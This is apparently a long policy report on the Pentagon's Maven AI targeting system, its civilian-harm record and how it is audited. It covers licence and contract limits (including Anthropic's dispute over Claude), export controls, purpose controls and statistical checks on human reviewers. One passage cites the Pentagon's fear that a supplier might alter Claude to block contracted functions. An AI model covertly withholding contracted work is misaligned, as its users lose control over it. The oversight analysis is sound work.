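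Even if all this works, total civilian deaths can rise while deaths per strike fall. For example, if detection halves the number of civilians killed in an average strike but makes targets so easy to find that commanders order three times as many strikes, the total rises by half. The extra strikes might shorten the war or hit people who would otherwise have killed more civilians, but that depends on strategy, and a detector's accuracy is not evidence for it.

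### What secret strike records leave open

The public record of these cases is uneven. People who worked on Maven tell reporters about the person in the bushes. Survivors and investigators reveal cases like Barisha, though Maven's part in that one took about seven years to become public. Nobody outside the military knows how many strikes reviewers stopped because of something the software found, or how many went ahead because a reviewer accepted a wrong flag. The few known cases are not enough to estimate either number.

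A fair comparison would need a record, for each strike, of whether a detector found the target, what the reviewer saw and for how long, and what was actually there. It would also have to compare strikes made under the same rules of engagement and in similar places, since the Somali figures mix the effects of the software and the rules. It should include cancelled strikes too, because if detection prevents deaths mainly by stopping bad strikes, a list of completed strikes will miss most of the benefit.

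The comparison would also have to be large. If the software reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20% to 15%, a worthwhile improvement, an investigator would need about 900 strikes with it and 900 without it to have a good chance of seeing the difference by the usual statistical standards. If it halved the share to 10%, about 200 of each would be enough. Airwars had 64 and 153, so even complete records for Somalia would have revealed only a very large effect.

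The war in Iran has involved enough strikes to compare targets that came from a detector with targets that came from older files, like the one on Minab. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that Central Command reported hitting more than 12,000 targets since the campaign began, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, though she added that the pace was not necessarily due to AI. If the Pentagon recorded the source of each target, an auditor with the right clearance could start the comparison now.

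## Keeping the system to its stated purpose

A reviewer only judges what an object is, and often cannot know how others will use the answer. Human review therefore cannot establish whether anyone approved using the detections for strikes, and even a full record of what reviewers saw before each strike would not show this.

An agency could use the confirmed list of 17 launchers from the desert example to count an adversary's launchers, check whether a state is keeping an arms agreement, warn an ally or plan an attack. The reviewer would see the same images and press the same buttons in each case.

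A reviewer who suspects a forbidden use can do little about it from the review screen. Rejecting a correct flag on a launcher would put a false entry in the record, which someone else might later rely on for a harmless purpose. Limits on the system's purpose have to come from elsewhere, and developers, suppliers and governments have tried licences, withdrawal from the work, export rules, contracts and controls inside the agency.

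### From drone video to air strikes

Google described its part in Maven as non-offensive in 2018. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore of US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes on one day. According to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, American aircraft hit seven facilities in Iraq and Syria that day, 2 February, in response to an attack that killed three US service members in Jordan. Moore said AI had also helped identify rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, some of which Central Command later reported destroying.

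She stressed that Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them or fire at them. She said that every step involving AI had "a human checking in at the end". If that is completely true, human review was working as promised while the Pentagon extended its use of the software from watching drone video to choosing what to bomb.

The military's use of the Maven Smart System changed in small steps. The 18th Airborne Corps tested it for targeting in 2020 and used it to help Ukraine in 2022. Central Command then tried the algorithms in exercises for about a year, and began using them in live operations after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Moore called this last step "a pretty seamless shift". That should worry anyone responsible for oversight, because a seamless shift has no obvious point at which somebody must decide whether to allow the new use. Central Command may well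 have had a written order for the change, but it does not appear to have published one.

The same exercises tested software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, and Moore said the software often did worse than people. By March 2026 the Pentagon was showing the public a version of the Maven Smart System that proposes ways to strike. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who had commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system. His opinion doesn't determine Maven's legal classification, but it is very hard to reconcile with "non-offensive".

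Manson's account suggests that the Pentagon's ambition for Maven was wider than Google's description from the start, and that the technology took several years to catch up. She told Hendrix that Drew Cukor, who ran Maven from day to day, put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence side of the military and delivering AI straight to operations. If she is right, Maven did not slowly drift from surveillance into a use its makers never meant. A supplier's description of a project is therefore poor evidence of what the customer intends, and an auditor should look for the customer's own statement of purpose.

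### What an open-source licence allows

A software licence is the copyright owner's permission to use the code. Ordinary open-source licences give that permission to military users too, though a developer who objects to military use might try to withhold it.

Permissive licences set few conditions. TensorFlow's, the Apache licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, including inside a secret product, as long as they keep the copyright notices. Under the GNU General Public License, a copyleft licence, anyone who passes on a modified version must offer the source code on the same terms. A stricter version, the AGPL, requires that the source code also be offered to people who use the modified software over a network. Ultralytics publishes its YOLO detectors under the AGPL.

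Copyleft determines who can get the source code but doesn't restrict how they use it. If a contractor modifies an Ultralytics detector and delivers it to an agency, the agency can demand the source code, which is useful for an audit. If the agency modifies the detector for its own analysts, it must provide the source code only to those analysts. In either case, the license allows the agency to use the detector for traffic counts or for target lists.

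The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open source, rules out any licence that restricts use in a particular field. Its examples are business and genetic research, but the rule also covers war. Software whose licence bars military use is therefore not open source under this definition, even if anyone can read and download the code.

Developers who defend the rule have practical reasons as well as a belief in users' freedom. A detector may depend on hundreds of packages. If each author excluded a different activity, an engineer would have to check hundreds of lists, and some combinations would leave no permitted use. The boundaries of an excluded activity are also unclear, since an army may use the same detector to find landmines, survey flood damage or plan an attack. And the people an author most wants to stop are less likely than other users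 to obey a licence.

Some developers have tried to restrict harmful uses through their licences. Douglas Crockford's licence for his software for handling JSON, a common data format, requires people to use it "for Good, not Evil". Debian, a large free collection of software, classes that licence as non-free. The Hippocratic License, which Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2019, forbids uses that violate human rights, but few large projects have adopted it. Publishers of model weights have been more willing to list forbidden uses, often through "responsible AI" licences, perhaps because a model usually comes from one organisation, while a library may have hundreds of contributors who would all have to agree.

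### Meta's bar on military use

Meta has put such a restriction on two recent vision models that could be useful for aerial imagery. Meta trained DINOv3 on 1.7 billion unlabelled images, and The Decoder describes it as especially useful where labelled data is scarce, as with satellite pictures. SAM 3 finds and outlines objects that match a short description.

Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) and *SAM License* (2025) contain the same clause, which prohibits using the material for activities subject to ITAR, the American rules on exporting arms and related technical data, or for end uses that trade controls prohibit, "including those related to military or warfare purposes". This could exclude every military use, or only those that sanctions or export law already forbid, which would be unlikely to include the US Army's own. Even on the narrower reading, the reference to ITAR would probably cover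 a detector built to guide a weapon. A cautious contractor would ask Meta which reading it intends before using either model.

| Software | Licence | Bars military use? |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow (Google) | Apache, permissive | No |
| Florence-2 (Microsoft) | MIT, permissive | No |
| YOLO detectors (Ultralytics) | AGPL, copyleft | No |
| DINOv2 and SAM 2 (Meta) | Apache, permissive | No |
| DINOv3 and SAM 3 (Meta) | Meta's own terms | Yes, though how widely is unclear |

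As the table shows, an agency that wants to avoid the restriction can use Meta's previous models or another company's, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Meta can't extend the new terms to its older models because their Apache licence is irrevocable.

There is no public record of Meta ending a licence or suing anyone over military use of DINOv3 or SAM 3. Meta does have some control over who downloads the files from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. A researcher who wanted SAM 3 for piecing together archaeological fragments reported there that his request for access had failed. He didn't know why, so the case shows only that Meta turns some people away. Those people may find the files elsewhere. Cubert's *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) is another company's copy, with the licence attached. The licence allows such copies and binds anyone who downloads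 them, but Meta no longer chooses who can do so.

If somebody broke the terms, Meta could end their licence and require them to delete the model, but it would first have to find out. Outsiders cannot tell which weights a retrained detector on a classified network started from. American law also limits Meta's remedies against its own government. A copyright owner can claim compensation when a federal agency, or a contractor acting with its consent, infringes the copyright, but cannot get a court order to stop the infringement.

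The best-known breach concerns Llama, Meta's language model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted it for military use, which Meta's terms then prohibited. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not recall weights that were already public. Within days, it announced an exception to the ban for American national security agencies and their contractors.

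A licence restriction like Meta's still has some value. The Pentagon's 2026 software instruction requires programmes to examine the licences of their substantial open-source components, and a company that hopes to win defence contracts has reason to avoid a copyright dispute. The restriction will therefore deter careful users more than careless or hostile ones. An agency may also have a separate written agreement that outsiders don't know about, so an auditor who finds one of these models in a military system should ask for any such agreement before calling the use a breach.

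### Google leaves Maven and returns to defence work

A company can also stop doing the work. After Gizmodo's report in March 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the Maven contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that included a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

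Google kept working until 2019, when its contract ended because of the protest. Kraus reports that the Maven team then kept using Google's algorithms, which a different company maintained. That arrangement lasted until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its Maven work. The purchase was unrelated to the protest.

The Pentagon could continue Maven after Google left because it was able to keep what Google had built. The right to keep trained weights makes an agency less dependent on one supplier, but it also prevents a supplier from withdrawing its work if it objects to how the agency uses it. A company that wants to be able to withdraw its work has to reserve that right in the contract, and the agency has good reasons to refuse. Google's departure did not affect the Pentagon's right to use TensorFlow, because Google had already given everyone irrevocable permission to use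 it.

Kraus adds that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Its executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis argued at the time that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, Google had agreed to provide its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

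Google's withdrawal had effects. The Maven team member who blamed Google for the deaths in Kabul was at least in a position to know whether the company's resistance had delayed the work on drone video. The pledge also restrained Google for almost seven years. But it was a company policy, and no one outside Google could enforce it once management changed its mind.

### The export rule of January 2020

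The United States has regulated software for analysing overhead imagery, though for a different purpose. On 6 January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export one type of this software to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) justified the rule on the grounds that the software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's analysis, called the rule the first export control on civilian and military technology written explicitly for a kind of AI software.

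The rule covered software specially designed for training a neural network to analyse geospatial imagery, but only if the software had four features. It had to let a user pick out examples of an object on a screen, even out differences of scale, colour and rotation between those examples, train the network on them, and then find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns. In the view of the law firm WSGR, software that lacked any of these features was probably outside the rule, although separate programs that had all four when combined could fall within it. A finished detector also seems to have been outside the rule, because it no longer trains anything.

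These export regulations do not apply to published code. Under the current text of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance through an open website. This definition plainly covers TensorFlow, but whether it covers SAM 3 is less clear, because Meta vets downloads and allows people to pass the files on only under its own terms.

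The control was also temporary, and it has probably lapsed. Such a rule lasts one year, and the government may extend it twice while it seeks agreement from the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The pandemic kept the group from meeting formally in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control a second time, until 6 January 2023. Any further extension needed a decision by a senior official and a published notice.

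The export control on the software appears to have expired on 6 January 2023. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the regulation checked in June 2026, still lists the software, but it gives that expiry date and records no later amendment. The same table still contains an epoxy resin whose date passed in 2016, so the department evidently leaves expired entries in place. Unless it has moved the software to another part of the control list, most exports would now need no licence, except those to sanctioned countries or barred recipients, or for prohibited uses.

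The rule would not have limited Maven's purpose even while it was in force. It regulated who abroad could obtain the software, and its only exception was for the American government's own use. An official reviewing an application could consider how a foreign buyer intended to use the software, so an export licence might restrict that buyer, but the rule did not restrict the Pentagon.

### A supplier's terms in the Maven Smart System

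Contract terms are the strongest tool a supplier has, because the customer has signed them. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how far such terms can restrict a customer. Until then, Anthropic's language model, Claude, had powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System, which are separate from the detectors. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

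The government looked for another supplier, but President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also called the department undisputedly free to choose its AI vendor. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop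 it performing functions that the contract allowed. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

A supplier can therefore refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, but the customer can leave. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had all agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Much of the Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude came from having prepared only one company's models for those networks, and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said the Pentagon would never again depend on a single company. With several suppliers available, each will have less power to insist on limits.

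The content of the terms matters too, because neither of Anthropic's limits would have kept Maven to non-offensive work. Using a detector to find a launcher abroad for an air strike is not domestic surveillance, and if a person approves the strike, the system isn't a fully autonomous weapon either. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon was using Claude through the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran, so a model could support targeting on a large scale without necessarily breaking either limit.

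### Who should decide

Engineers who refuse military work often argue that they have a say in how their software is used only until they hand it over. Joseph Redmon, who created the original YOLO detectors, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and its effects on privacy. Other researchers released a new version of YOLO two months later. His refusal kept his future work out of military systems, which may have been all he wanted, but it could not stop others from using the code he had already published.

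Companies accept the work partly because they can earn a lot of money, as Kraus points out, and partly because some of their staff believe in the cause. Cukor gave some of Maven's early suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women abducted by the Islamic State, because he thought better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. Another argument is that adversaries will build such systems anyway. That is a serious reason for a democracy to have the technology, but it doesn't help decide which uses to allow.

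Pentagon officials say that this last choice belongs to the government. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises their position as refusing to let private vendors dictate how the military uses a tool it has acquired. Their argument is strong, because voters can remove a president and legislators can question a secretary of defense, but nobody elected Google's engineers or Meta's lawyers. Suppliers with different politics could also impose contradictory limits on the same operation.

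The argument that suppliers should leave decisions about military use to elected government is weaker where the public cannot see what the government has decided. Maven's budget is classified, and voters can't judge a purpose they don't know about. "Any lawful use" also limits the military less than the phrase suggests, since many restrictions on military AI are Pentagon policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Officials who make this argument should therefore be willing to put their decisions in writing and show them to the legislature.

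The open-source developers who reject restrictions on use can accept most of this. Their rule applies only to the terms an author sets in a licence, so a parliament could still forbid any use by law. Many of them would presumably support a law on targeting, even though they would never write a ban on military use into a licence. The disagreement is sharper for engineers who distrust both their government and their employer, because they have no one better to leave the decision to.

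### Controls that reach the purpose

Inside the agency, a limit can apply when somebody uses a detection. It should start with a written authorisation that names the objects the detector may look for, the places, the permitted uses, the official who approved them and the date the approval ends. The wording should be specific enough for an auditor to check, such as "counting vehicles on these roads, with no transfer to target files" rather than "intelligence support".

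American military and intelligence units already write a similar document, called a proper use memorandum, when they want imagery of the United States. In it, the unit states what imagery it needs, how it will use the imagery and what legal authority it has. The procedure exists to protect people in the United States, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an equivalent for detections made abroad. But it shows that stating a purpose in advance is workable, even for units that handle a great deal of imagery.

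A system's purpose sometimes has to change. After an attack, a commander may have good reason to use existing detections of launchers to plan a strike, and people would soon ignore a rule that took months to amend. The authorisation can name someone who may approve a new use quickly and must record the reason. Such a record for Central Command's move from exercises to operations in 2023 would show who approved the move and which test results they had at the time.

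Access limits help enforce the authorisation. NGA counted more than 30,000 active users of the Maven Smart System in March 2026, and CSIS later estimated roughly 80,000 from the growth rate Palantir claimed. With that many people, an agency can't rely on everyone remembering what each set of detections is for. It can block analysts who count traffic from opening target files, and require targeting staff to get approval before searching traffic records. It can also leave out object classes that the purpose doesn't require. A detector with no label for people can't list where people were, although somebody could still look for them in the original video.

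Deleting records also protects against misuse. In the earlier example, someone searched a month of stored detections to find out where a driver went every evening. If the programme had deleted individual detections after a week and kept only the totals, it would still have had its traffic count, and the search would have revealed far less. Intelligence agencies dislike deleting data because old records sometimes turn out to be valuable. But old records can also be misused in ways nobody foresaw, so the authorisation should specify how long to keep them.

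A good place for a check in the Maven Smart System is the point where a user moves a detection into a targeting workflow, because that is where the new use first becomes visible in the system. If the detection was collected under an authorisation that excludes targeting, the agency could block the transfer or require a named official to approve it.

A usage log should record each search, transfer and export, with the user and the authorisation they relied on. If a unit with permission only to count vehicles has moved 40 detections into target files in a month, an auditor can ask about each of the 40 entries. This works only if the log covers the other software tools that receive Maven's detections, and if the person reading it does not report to the commander whose unit it covers. A log makes repeated misuse harder to hide, but it does not stop the first misuse, and officers can still copy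 coordinates from a screen by hand.

An agency makes all of these rules for itself and can withdraw them. Legislation is harder to undo. Congress can forbid a use outright, require the Pentagon to report every change of purpose, or refuse to pay for it. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme for searching large collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But it allowed some of the tools to continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and in 2006 the *National Journal* reported that parts of the programme had carried on under new names at another agency. A law that named Maven could fail in the same way, since the office that runs it has already changed its name once. A limit on a specific use, such as adding a machine's detections to a target file, would be safer because it would apply whatever the programme is called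 and whichever agency runs it.

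## Checking that the review still works

A usage log shows that a detection went into a target file, but not whether the person who accepted it looked at the image properly. Reviewers who did well in tests may get worse on the job as they tire, come to trust the detector or move to a new region. An agency therefore has to keep measuring their performance.

### Known images in the queue

The most direct check is to slip images with known answers into the reviewers' normal queue. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. For image analysis, the test images should include some that the model flagged wrongly, to show how many of its errors reviewers accept, and some that it flagged correctly, to show how many correct flags they reject.

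If a unit seeds 100 false flags and its reviewers accept 12, the best estimate is that they accept 12 per cent of false flags, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 20 per cent. In the desert example, which has 200 false alarms, reviewers could therefore put between 14 and 40 wrong entries on the confirmed list. The list also has 17 real launchers, so between about 30 and 55 per cent of its entries could be correct.

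If the reviewers accepted 120 of 1,000 seeds, the interval would narrow to between 10 and 14 per cent. At ten false seeds a day, the test would take 100 days. A small unit will have to accept rough figures, and figures for individual reviewers will be rougher still. The unit should decide in advance what result would make it add reviewers or stop using the detector, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

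The seeds have to be as hard to judge as the detector's real flags. Good ones come from past false alarms that other evidence later settled, such as a pipe truck mistaken for a launcher until a drone filmed it from the side. Reviewers must not be able to recognize a seed by its old date or a familiar scene. The software must also remove every seed from the record once the reviewer has answered, or a launcher that doesn't exist could end up in a target file. An agency that can't guarantee this should run the test on a separate copy of the system.

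### What a low rejection rate means

When reviewers reject very few flags, the detector may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped checking them. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish these cases, as an example with two invented units shows.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags in a month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False flags among them | 50 | 500 |
| Flags the reviewers rejected | 50 | 50 |
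| False flags they accepted | 2 | 450 |
| Seeded false flags rejected, out of 100 | 96 | 10 |

Nearly half of Unit B's confirmed list is wrong, but both units reject 5 per cent of their flags, so their monthly reports would look the same. Unit B doesn't have the figures in the second and fourth rows of the table, because it doesn't know which real flags are false. It does know how its reviewers treated the seeds, which is enough to reveal the difference between the two units.

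The seeds also make it possible to estimate how many of the detector's flags are false:

share of flags that are false = (share of all flags rejected − share of right seeds rejected) ÷ (share of false seeds rejected − share of right seeds rejected)

If Unit B's reviewers reject none of the right seeds, the estimate is 5 per cent ÷ 10 per cent, or half. With only 100 false seeds, the real share could be anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent, but even 30 per cent would be too high for a good detector. If reviewers reject right and false seeds equally often, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, since their decisions then contain no information about what is in the images.

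A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous. The detector may be poor, or the reviewers may distrust it and reject real launchers, in which case they will also reject many of the correct seeds. Supervisors should not respond to either problem by setting a target for rejections, because reviewers can meet a target by rejecting flags at random.

### Times and second opinions

The time reviewers spend on each decision is easy to record. An average of 20 seconds may hide the fact that reviewers spent 2 seconds on half of the flags and 38 on the rest, so an auditor should ask for the full distribution, broken down by hour of the shift. Times reveal skipped checks but not mistaken ones, so they are more useful when combined with seeds. If reviewers accept far more false seeds when they answer in under five seconds, the unit has evidence for setting a minimum review time.

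In a blind second review, someone takes a random sample of past decisions and gives the same images to another reviewer, who doesn't see the original answers. If this reviewer also gets more time and the whole frame, the comparison shows roughly how much haste and cropping worsened the original decisions.

Simple agreement between the two reviewers can be misleading. In the desert, the original reviewer accepts about 17 per cent of flags. Two people who each accepted 17 per cent at random would still agree on 72 per cent of flags, because both would reject most of them. If real reviewers agree on 90 per cent, they have gained 18 of the 28 percentage points possible beyond chance, or 64 per cent, a figure statisticians call kappa. Blind review finds carelessness and inconsistency, but finding the mistakes that everyone makes requires seeds.

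### Looking for misses

None of these checks covers the tiles the detector left unflagged, about 9,780 in the desert example. Suppose reviewers open 1,000 of them at random and find no launchers. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of *n* items contains no cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of cases is about 3 ÷ *n*. Up to 0.3 per cent of the unflagged tiles, or about 29, could therefore still hold a launcher. The whole area contains only 20 launchers, so the sample can't rule out that the detector missed all of them. Tripling the sample would lower the upper limit to about ten tiles, still half the number of launchers.

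For rare objects, starting from the objects works better than starting from the tiles. The agency can list every launcher found by other means, such as an intercepted signal or a pilot's report, and check whether the detector had flagged it. If the detector flagged nine out of ten, its estimated recall is 90 per cent, with an interval from about 60 to 98 per cent. That interval is wide, but ten launchers provide more information about recall than 1,000 empty tiles. The main weakness of this method is that launchers found by other means may be easier to see than the rest.

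The agency can also park its own vehicles, some under nets, in places the analysts don't know about. It can also run a second detector, trained on different data, over the same images and have people check the tiles where the two disagree. Reviewers can combine this with the search just below the threshold and with searches of known hiding places, such as roads near a missile garrison. A small random sample is still useful for finding failures that nobody thought of.

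Seeding the unflagged tiles with known launchers also helps test the people searching them. If the searchers overlook three of ten seeds, their failure to find other launchers is weaker evidence that there are none. The searchers also do better on this test than they would without the seeds, because seeding makes launchers more common and so keeps the searchers more alert.

### Going back to see what was there

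The best evidence of whether a flag was correct is what someone later finds at the location. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, which Oliverio reported, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the Pentagon should use after-action reviews to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. He asked how far it was verifying the accuracy of "all these 1000s of strikes".

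Reviews after strikes are necessary but give a biased sample, because they cover only the flags that somebody acted on. A burnt-out truck may also be hard to tell from a burnt-out launcher. An agency can get a less biased result by choosing accepted and rejected flags at random and checking them with another sensor the same day, before the vehicles move. Checking the rejected flags shows how many real targets the reviewers discard.

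Any such comparison depends on records. The opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) recounts that the department, when pressed about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If that is right, nobody can now compare those strikes with others. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told the September hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. At the moment of decision, the system should therefore save the image as the reviewer saw it, the box, label and score, the threshold, the checksum of the weights, and any other source on the screen.

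### When reviewers' answers train the next detector

An agency that retrains its detector needs new labels, and it can get them from the reviewers' decisions with little extra work. Accepted flags become examples of launchers, and rejected flags become examples of other things. The next detector then learns the reviewers' mistakes along with their correct answers.

In the desert example, the reviewer accepted 17 launchers and 20 other objects. If all 37 go into the training data as launchers, more than half of the new examples are mislabeled. Suppose ten of the 20 are pipe trucks. The new detector will probably give pipe trucks higher scores than the old one did, and reviewers may accept a truck more readily if its score is 0.90 instead of 0.75. The trucks they accept then go into the next round of training data.

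The reviewer also rejected one real launcher, perhaps because of its unusual paint. Training on this label makes the detector less likely to flag similar vehicles. Their scores may then fall below the threshold, so no reviewer would see them and be able to correct the mistake. The two launchers in unflagged tiles have the same effect if the engineers treat every unflagged tile as empty.

Testing on the same labels would hide all this. The old detector flagged every launcher in the reviewed set, so its recall would appear to be 100 per cent. Its precision would appear to be 17 per cent (37 of 218 flags), when it is actually 8 per cent.

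Pierson wants the Pentagon to approve computer vision as a "living capability", with retraining and performance monitoring built into the authorisation. She also wants shared facilities for continuous labelling and validation. Frequent retraining keeps a detector up to date but repeats the loop more often, so the labels need a source outside the review queue.

The simplest precaution is to train only on decisions that a second blind reviewer or later evidence has confirmed. Engineers should leave out doubtful cases instead of forcing them into one class. They should test each version on images labelled by people who never saw the detector's boxes. They should also keep the seeds out of training, since a detector that has learned them will stop flagging the false ones. NGA feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems, but it does not appear to have published how it checks those observations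 first.

### Eight hours of training

The U.S. Army is developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate the Maven Smart System. It taught future trainers for a week in February 2026 and plans to add the system to the core curriculum for mid-career officers at its staff college. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said units were getting Maven so fast that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible.

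Eight hours is probably enough to learn how to operate the platform, but the platform also covers maps, weather and troop locations, so only part of the course can be about imagery. The Army's announcement describes the aim as practical use and faster, better-informed decisions. It does not mention practice on the detector's mistakes, which is the kind of training that Bahner and colleagues' experiment supports. The course may still include such practice, and the syllabus would show whether it does.

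A short course could end with a queue of 50 flags, including false ones from the region where the soldiers will serve. The unit could then repeat the exercise every few months. If reviewers were told immediately after each seeded flag whether they had judged it correctly, the in-service check would also train them.

### What the public can learn

An agency can run all these checks and still keep the results secret. According to Kraus, Maven became exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests soon after the 2018 controversy over Google. Its budget is also classified, although the Pentagon's latest request includes a public total of $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control. If the Maven Smart System now has its own budget line, outsiders may learn what it costs, but not how often its users accept a wrong flag.

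The exemption has a legitimate purpose. An adversary who knew that a detector finds only 45 per cent of launchers in snow would wait for snow. But there is less reason to keep secret how often a unit tests its reviewers, how many people do the checking or whether anyone samples unflagged images. The Pentagon could publish those facts without helping an adversary hide launchers.

In practice, the public learns about Maven through journalists, whistleblowers, outside investigators such as Airwars, and occasionally a court. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) recounts a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's AI chief gave in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI. He stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System that helped send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is about 21 targets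 an hour, but the declaration gives no error rate.

Members of Congress can see classified material, but an individual member can't force the Pentagon to hand it over. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped select the school at Minab. According to Oliverio, they were still waiting for the findings in September.

### Inspectors and testers after the cuts

Inspectors general can demand a department's internal records. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. Then two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department stopped work anyway. They ended funding for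 a shared data platform that was on track to open in October 2025, lost or reassigned many of the staff, and stopped holding steering committee meetings.

The inspector general blamed slow hiring and weak guidance from the committee as well as the cuts. The committee didn't assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024. The loss of the data platform matters for checking a detector because the platform could have given investigators one place to match reports of civilian harm with strike records.

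The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure compliance with federal law. The under secretary for policy did not agree that one was needed, so the recommendation remained unresolved. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties on civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026).

Just Security has also reported doubts about the inspector general's independence, after the administration abruptly dismissed the previous one and took nearly a year to install a successor with earlier ties to the administration. The May report criticises the department plainly, which is some evidence against the worst of these doubts, but it did not examine Maven's detectors or reviewers. That month, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) also announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command selects and strikes targets.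 This evaluation could cover the software if the command uses it for targeting and the inspectors ask about it.

The Pentagon also has an office for operational testing, which judges whether major systems work under realistic conditions and reports to Congress each year. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to about half that, saying some of its functions were redundant. A smaller office can observe fewer tests and has to rely more on programmes' reports of their own tests. An overseer should therefore ask whether anyone outside Maven has tested its reviewers and detectors together.

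### What Congress has required

Recent defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set military policy, contain several reporting duties, most of them about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on these weapons, report every year until the end of 2029 on lethal systems it approves or deploys, and give notice within 30 days when it waives the directive. A detector whose flags a person reviews will usually fall outside all three duties.

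The act for fiscal year 2026 comes closer, since its Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress set no performance thresholds. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. The Maven Smart System easily qualifies, but a detector that 50 analysts use might not if the Pentagon counted it separately. The Pentagon could include reviewers' acceptance rates in the framework along with the model's precision, but it is free to leave them out. ARI, an advocacy group, also welcomes the act's performance-tracking requirements for intelligence agencies' AI, which may be relevant to NGA.

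The bills for fiscal year 2027 go further. The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would also extend the autonomous-weapons policy to software that influences decisions about force, including systems for "target development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate version would set up a repository of failures and require training in how to question, override or switch off a system's output.

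Neither bill was law in the summer of 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had voted on 14 July against starting debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers normally agree on a final text in December or January, so an overseer needs to check which provisions survived.

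An incident repository would help only if people recognised the incidents. As Just Security points out, most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on the software. If a detector labels a pipe truck a launcher and a reviewer agrees, the software has not crashed and the unit may never discover the mistake. Seeds and follow-up images would reveal some of these errors so that people could report them.

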